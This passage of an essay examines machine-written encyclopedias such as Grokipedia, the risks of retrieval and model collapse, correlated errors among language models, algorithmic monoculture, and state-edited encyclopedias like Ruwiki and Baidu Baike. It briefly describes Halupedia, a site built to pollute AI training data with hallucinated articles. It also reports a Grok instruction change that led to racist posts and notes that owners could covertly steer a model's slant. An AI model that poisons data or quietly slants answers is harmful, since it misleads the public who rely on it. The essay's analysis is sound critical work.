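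Programs may also be reading Grokipedia more than people do. DiResta and Robertson found that the site's counter recorded over 83 million views of its entry on Barack Obama. Similarweb estimated only 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June, so many of those views probably came from programs.

An answer that cites Grokipedia is not necessarily wrong, and many entries there are accurate. The site's five-month halt posed a clearer risk. A chatbot that relied on the frozen SpaceX entry that summer could have told people the company was still private. DiResta and Robertson warned of this but reported no example.

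Grokipedia is a small part of the machine-written text that chatbots cite, and estimates of the total vary widely. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), a detection program classified 38.9 percent of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as machine-written, and 42.7 percent in June. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of several AI search tools, put the figure at 7.3 percent for ChatGPT, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 14.7 percent for Google's Gemini.

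The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. *RAG Collapse* used two types of prompt, "entity" and "editorial", and in June the machine-written share was 45.8 percent for one and 27.5 percent for the other. Any error in the detection program would also shift the results. *Synthetic Sources?* covers only the pages that its program could download. Neither number can be generalized to all of ChatGPT's answers.

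Two studies, one of the web and one of citations, found that machine-written pages are mostly on less prominent sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found them to be rarest among the pages most central to the web's network of links, and rarer on government and university sites than on commercial ones. In *Synthetic Sources?*, the 25 most-cited websites accounted for only 2.9 percent of the machine-written pages. A chatbot that gave priority to well-known sites would therefore avoid most machine-written text, but it would also miss many good small sites.

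*RAG Collapse* also reports that a model's answers collapse when it retrieves only documents it wrote itself. This is a worst case, since real searches return text from a mixture of authors. Grokipedia comes closer to this case than most sites because Grok sometimes cites Grokipedia or its own conversations while writing entries.

### An encyclopedia of things that never happened

Halupedia, which opened in 2026, contains only hallucinated articles. Its creators, Bartłomiej Strama and Tomasz Mamala, started it as a way to pollute AI training data. A language model invents each article when somebody first clicks a link to it, often with fake scholars and citations. Users choose the titles, so many popular pages are about politics or internet jokes.

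Halupedia is probably not much of a danger to training data. Its name shows that it is a joke, and a company can exclude the whole site with one line in a filter. The risk is greater in retrieval, where a program may receive one extract from a page without any sign that the site is a joke. Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots cite it.

The site shows how cheap it has become to produce text that looks well sourced. Someone who wanted to deceive people would choose a more respectable name and could put the same invented articles on hundreds of websites.

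### How an error could come back through Wikipedia

An error in Wikipedia can spread further than one on an obscure site because both people and AI systems rely on Wikipedia. The error can also seem confirmed if another source copies it and is later cited to support it, which Wikipedians call circular sourcing.

The claim that DiResta's team censored 22 million tweets could spread this way. Grokipedia printed it, with Benz as the source. A chatbot could repeat it, and a hurried reporter could put it in a newspaper without saying where it came from. A Wikipedia editor could then cite the newspaper in good faith. The citation would pass every check Wikipedia requires, because the source is real and published and says what the editor claims. Chatbots could then cite both Wikipedia and the newspaper, although the claim would still rest on Benz.

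Grokipedia also makes it easier to mistake a copied claim for independent confirmation. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's text was usually much closer in meaning to the matching Wikipedia article than to other Wikipedia pages. A chatbot that finds the same date in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source for it. Journalists who copied from Wikipedia caused the same problem before language models existed, but models copy far more and seldom mention it.

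It's hard to say how much machine-written text Wikipedia already contains. An earlier paper that Bayer and Mitchsavl mention estimated that "as many as 5%" of new English articles contained significant amounts of it. That figure came from two detection programs, Binoculars and GPTZero, and tests of such programs have had discouraging results.

In a 2025 benchmark by Quaremba and colleagues, which Bayer and Mitchsavl summarize, four models wrote paragraphs, summarized Wikipedia text and changed its style, in three languages. Detectors that the researchers had trained for the task recognized machine text with an average accuracy of 78 percent. Detectors without such training, including Binoculars, averaged 58 percent, not much better than chance. The benchmark did not test two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students edit Wikipedia, later found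 Pangram highly accurate on Wikipedia text. *Synthetic Sources?* also used Pangram.

Even 78 percent accuracy would be far too low for screening new articles. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new articles are machine-written and that a detector classifies 78 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag 39 of the 50 machine-written articles and 209 of the 950 that people wrote, so only about one flagged article in six would be machine-written. This is a good reason for English Wikipedia's rule that a detector's score alone can't justify deleting a page.

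Korean Wikipedia has more reliable figures, because WikiVault tags its translations, but most other editions have no such record.

### The smallest languages

Training on bad text could matter most for small languages such as Greenlandic, whose Wikipedia closed after faulty machine translations filled it. English has an enormous amount of older human writing to dilute the errors, and this kind of dilution protected the models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained. Greenlandic has under 60,000 speakers, and an encyclopedia could be a large part of the text a company can find in the language. If somebody publishes a model's bad translations, the next model may learn incorrect grammar from them. People who trust the new model may then publish more mistakes, with few fluent readers around to object.

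Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that model collapse threatens communities with little written data more than others, because it removes uncommon material first and makes training less efficient. They do not measure what has happened to translation into Greenlandic or any similar language. Someone could test the argument by training two translation models, one with the faulty articles and one without, and asking fluent speakers to compare the translations.

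The clearest harm so far has come through Wikipedia in a small language, and it affected readers directly, whether or not any model trained on the text. There is good evidence that chatbots retrieve and cite a lot of machine-written text, but not yet of how often this makes their answers wrong. Many of their known errors have a different cause. The AI Overview that stated James Keene was serving life for murder cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain that claim, so better sources would not have prevented the error. For training, the evidence of harm comes from small experiments and mathematics, and the published loss figures show no general degradation.

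## What follows if one model supplies the facts most people see?

Even if machine-written text did later models no harm, and the best model got more facts right than Wikipedia, critics would still have a reason to object if most people relied on that one model. Few readers check what a reference work tells them. They depend on people who use a different source to point out disagreements, which only works while there is a different source.

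The worry is about the factual baseline, the account of the facts that most people see first and treat as settled. This worry applies to any dominant source, whether a model or volunteers write it. Google's AI Overviews already reach roughly a quarter of the world's people each month.

### Three sources or one

Suppose a reader looks up a yes-or-no question in three sources and goes with the majority. Each source is right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 85.7 percent of the time (0.95³), and exactly two are right 13.5 percent of the time (3 × 0.95² × 0.05), so the majority is right 99.3 percent of the time.

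If all three sources copy one model, they make the same errors, so the majority is right 95 percent of the time, the same as any one of them.

The reader also loses the warning that disagreement between sources gives her. Independent sources disagree on about 14 percent of questions, which shows her where to check further, and they agree on a wrong answer only once in 8,000 questions. The copies never disagree and agree on a wrong answer once in 20 questions, so comparing them makes her more confident but not more accurate.

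If one of three sources is independent and the other two are copies of each other, the majority answer is still only 95 percent accurate, because the copies always outvote the independent source. But the independent source disagrees with them on 9.5 percent of questions, so readers can at least see that an answer may be wrong.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

A shared source may not be worth having even if it is more accurate than whatever people would use otherwise. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

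In their model, two firms each want to hire one person, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both buyers get the same one. If both buy it, the firm that picks second has to take the vendor's second choice, whereas its own recruiters would have given the candidates an independent second look.

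In a hypothetical example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whoever hires them. A firm's own recruiters rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the vendor does so 60 percent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival buys the ranking |
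|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm buys the ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better by buying, whatever its rival does, so both buy and each gets 1.236. If neither had bought, each would have got 1.241. Although each firm chooses sensibly, both end up worse off by less than half a percent.

The theorem needs two conditions:

1. When two independent rankings disagree about first place, the top choice in either one is better, on average, than its second choice.
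2. The firm that picks second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

The vendor's advantage must also be fairly small. If its ranking were nearly perfect, both firms would gain from buying it.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to encyclopedias, because two firms can't hire the same person but any number of readers can use the same fact. The incentives are similar, though, because each reader who picks the most accurate source ignores how much her independent check would have helped everyone else.

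Raghavan has since become less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden conclude that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". They describe the gap in the 2021 result as modest and say it appears only under particular conditions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reached a similar view of a related hiring market. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that recruiters share biases, so their judgments would not really be independent even without a single algorithm.

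The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is about exploration. If patients choose between two treatments by taking the one with the better record so far, a few unlucky early results may lead everyone who sees the same record to drop the better treatment for good. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all drop it. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better option more often.

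This objection applies more to reference works than to hiring. Firms can't all hire the same candidate, so most have to try somebody further down the list, but nothing forces readers to look beyond the first answer. The effect shrinks if even a small share of people ignore the recommendation.

### How often models make the same mistake

Real models are somewhere between independent sources and copies of one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. In one set, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose among the wrong options at random. On average they did so 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

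Kim and colleagues compared models two at a time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine judges with that correlation are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. The majority of the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member alone.

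The test probably overstates the problem for plain facts. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagree on many of the items.

Language models can also fail together in mathematics, where there is less room for interpretation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent, although the correlations between pairs of models implied only about 2.3 percent. Checking models two at a time can therefore understate how often all of them fail together. The 5.2 percent figure rests on only 17 problems, and the plausible range is 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

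Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims. One comparison used each model's internal activity to judge which claims it accepted. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for two models from different families, although the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26.

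If two sources each have an error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). At an error rate of 5 percent, that chance is 0.25 percent if the sources are independent, 1.5 percent if the correlation is 0.26 and 2.0 percent if it is 0.36. Using a model from a different family, which lowers the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, helps about as much as cutting each source's error rate from 5 to 4 percent.

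Chatbots that search the web can also differ in the sources they use. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, reports an audit of six commercial chatbots' answers to questions about the day's news. The chatbots relied on distinct sets of sources, so their mistakes may overlap less than exam results suggest.

The evidence that models write alike on questions with no single right answer is more disputed. A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues called this sameness an "artificial hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined three of its main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found them weaker than Jiang and colleagues had claimed. Much of the similarity arose simply because the models were answering the same prompt, though some remained after the reanalysis accounted for this.

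### Accurate summaries that shift opinions

A shared source can also influence people without getting any facts wrong. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this on 1,912 Americans. Each person read summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for teaching on the histories and cultures of students of color. The summaries came from Wikipedia or OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote one version without political instructions, one with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. All were factually accurate.

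After each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

The ordinary GPT-4o summary shifted readers' opinions by 0.1 points, about half as much as the deliberately liberal one. The liberal version shifted the opinions of readers of every political leaning, while the conservative version mainly affected conservative readers.

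These effects are small and come from two events and one older model. Shu and colleagues measured opinions straight after reading, so the effects may fade. The comparison shows that the choice of text made a difference, but not which text was more neutral. But if people read many works that lean in different directions, the effects partly cancel out across the public. If nearly everyone reads the same model, a shift of 0.1 points goes the same way for everyone, even if nobody intends it.

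### What an owner or a state can do

Owners can also cause the shift on purpose. In July 2025, Grok posted racist and antisemitic material on X after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims. Shu and colleagues cite this as a case of developers steering a model. The output was so extreme that people could see something had gone wrong, but an instruction to put one side's case a little later in each article would be far harder to notice. The July change affected the chatbot, about three months before Grokipedia opened, and nobody outside xAI can say whether the encyclopedia's instructions have changed in a similar way.

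Changing a small share of an encyclopedia's articles can affect a much larger share of what people read. Russia's Ruwiki, which opened in June 2023, is a copy of Russian Wikipedia that its editors adjust to fit Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the originals. More than 97 percent were exact copies. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75 percent, but the originals of those articles drew 14.2 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views. About half of the changed articles had new wording, and the rest differed only in elements such as references or images.

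About 44 percent of the changes to content concerned the invasion of Ukraine, mainly which country a place belongs to, international sanctions, and the words used for the war. Ruwiki's editors worked mostly during office hours, which suggests they were paid staff. The data come from the site's first months and leave out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote themselves. A reader who checks a few pages on chemistry or football will find them accurate, and may then trust the page on Crimea.

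Ruwiki also takes material from the Great Russian Encyclopedia. Prospect traces that encyclopedia back to the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, which began publication in 1926 and aimed to "show the superiority of socialist culture over the culture of the capitalist world". The Soviet state had to print and distribute its version, and old volumes stayed on people's shelves. A website's owner can replace the text for every reader at once, as xAI did with much of Grokipedia in March 2026.

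China's baseline encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, began as a substitute for Wikipedia. Baidu, the country's largest search company, opened it in 2006 while censors were blocking Wikipedia. According to Associated Press' *Baidu debuts online encyclopedia*, users wrote the entries, but the company warned that it would delete attacks on the government. Baidu Baike now has more than 30 million entries. In early 2026 Baidu launched BaiduWiki, which offers a million of them in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Japanese. The South China Morning Post reports that AI agents translated them.

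When Hong Kong Free Press (2023) asked an earlier version of Baidu's ERNIE model what had happened in China in 1989, it received the reply that the model had no relevant information. Machine translation makes it easy to carry the gaps in one country's encyclopedia into other languages.

Nobody seems to have compared BaiduWiki's entries systematically with Wikipedia's, and a comparison would be hard to interpret. Citizen Lab's *Who's the Boss?* (2013), which matched thousands of Chinese Wikipedia articles with their counterparts on Baidu Baike and a rival site, warned that censorship is hard to identify where users write most of the text. A gap could come from a censor, a cautious user or a lack of interest. Chinese chatbots may spread such gaps further than BaiduWiki does. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese companies' models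 compete well abroad despite censorship.

### Wikipedia as the existing baseline

Defenders of machine writing can fairly reply that the world already depends on one source, Wikipedia. It was the ninth most visited website in 2024, and both search engines and AI systems use it. If three chatbots repeat an error from the same Wikipedia article, comparing their answers will not reveal it, just as comparing three copies of Grok would not reveal an error they all share.

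Wikipedia's supporters answer that it is one publication with many authors, and that no single person can decide its position. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes a test of this in November 2025, when Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said on television that the article titled "Gaza genocide" fell short of the site's standard of neutrality. He had proposed that it report who had accepted the description and who had rejected it. Many editors objected, and one reminded him that he was "just an editor". Whoever was right about the article, Wales could not change it by himself, and anyone can read the argument. The owner of a model does not need the agreement of other editors to change its answers.

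Critics see the same community as closed to people who disagree with it. In 2026 Larry Sanger tried to start a group to change Wikipedia's rules on representing viewpoints, and Wikipedia banned him. In Techdirt, Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, defends the ban, arguing that he recruited followers in a way that broke rules meant to keep discussions fair. She may be right about the rules, but the ban will not reassure readers who already distrust the editors. Those readers can copy the text and start their own encyclopedia, though no such project has attracted nearly as many readers as Wikipedia.

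### Do models agree because they are right?

Models sometimes agree because they are both right, so Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models got wrong. But a test's answer key can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found one on which all 37 chose the same answer that was marked wrong, and six more on which 36 did. It concluded that the models had agreed because the test was flawed. Such cases were rare, so faulty questions probably explain only a small part of the shared errors in larger studies.

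One accurate source can also be more reliable than several less accurate independent ones. If three independent sources are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority answer is right 97.2 percent of the time, so a single source that is right 99 percent of the time does better. But the three sources disagree on 27 percent of questions, which shows readers where to be careful. Readers who have only the single source can't tell which 1 percent of its answers are wrong.

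### Would rivals divide the public?

If each side had its own encyclopedia, people might read the one that suited them. Shu and colleagues' results give this fear some support, because the conservative summary mostly moved readers further in the direction they already leaned. A single encyclopedia at least gives opponents a reason to argue over the same sentences.

Competition between encyclopedias also does little for people who can reach only one of them. China blocks every edition of Wikipedia, so BaiduWiki gives a reader in Paris another encyclopedia to compare but doesn't help a reader in Beijing. Even with rival encyclopedias under different governments, most people could still have access to only one.

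### Ways to avoid depending on one source

A rival encyclopedia is a useful check only if it does its own research, so the many Grokipedia entries that closely copy Wikipedia don't provide one. Independent research is expensive, and a publisher who gives articles away has little reason to pay for it. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to encourage such research, since a firm gains by knowing something its rivals don't, but their argument fits employers better than free encyclopedias.

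Public logs of Grok's instructions and articles would help readers contest its decisions and let outsiders connect a new instruction with a new slant in the articles. They would not help with unintentional errors that nobody has noticed.

Outside audits can find such mistakes. In an audit that Stanford HAI reports, chatbots answered about 79 percent of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89 to 91 percent elsewhere. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A Hindi speaker comparing several chatbots might never have discovered the lower accuracy, because all of them did worst in Hindi.

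An auditor normally needs to know the right answers to find errors that models share, but Gorbett and colleagues tested a method that finds some of them without that knowledge. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". One of the two must be false, so two models that each accept both claims share an error, even if the auditor can't tell which claim is false. In the models' written answers, this method identified between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors. It misses errors that models make consistently, so it would not flag two chatbots that both say Feist's father died in 2021 and both deny that he was alive in 2022.

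Researchers could audit this more directly by putting several thousand settled questions to the leading chatbots and encyclopedias, counting how often all of them give the same wrong answer, and tracing those answers to the pages they share. Nobody seems to have done this for encyclopedic facts.

Showing disagreement helps readers who will never open a log or an audit. The idea is old. Prospect notes that Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, which began to appear in 1751, had around 150 named contributors and put radical and orthodox articles in the same work. A chatbot could do something similar by telling the reader that most of the pages it found give one date but seem to copy each other, and that an official record gives another. But readers shouldn't see a crank's objection beside every established fact, so somebody still has to decide which disagreements to mention.

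Asking one model for several answers is a poor substitute for asking several different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and their co-authors found that prompting reliably makes answers more varied, but varied answers can share the same mistake. Chen found that a mixture of different models beat repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest pooling all the sources. In their hiring simulations, a shared ranking that combined every firm's information did better than firms using their own information separately. An AI answer that drew on truly independent works could likewise be more accurate than any of them. But they doubt that pooling is always practical, and someone would still have to produce the separate works.
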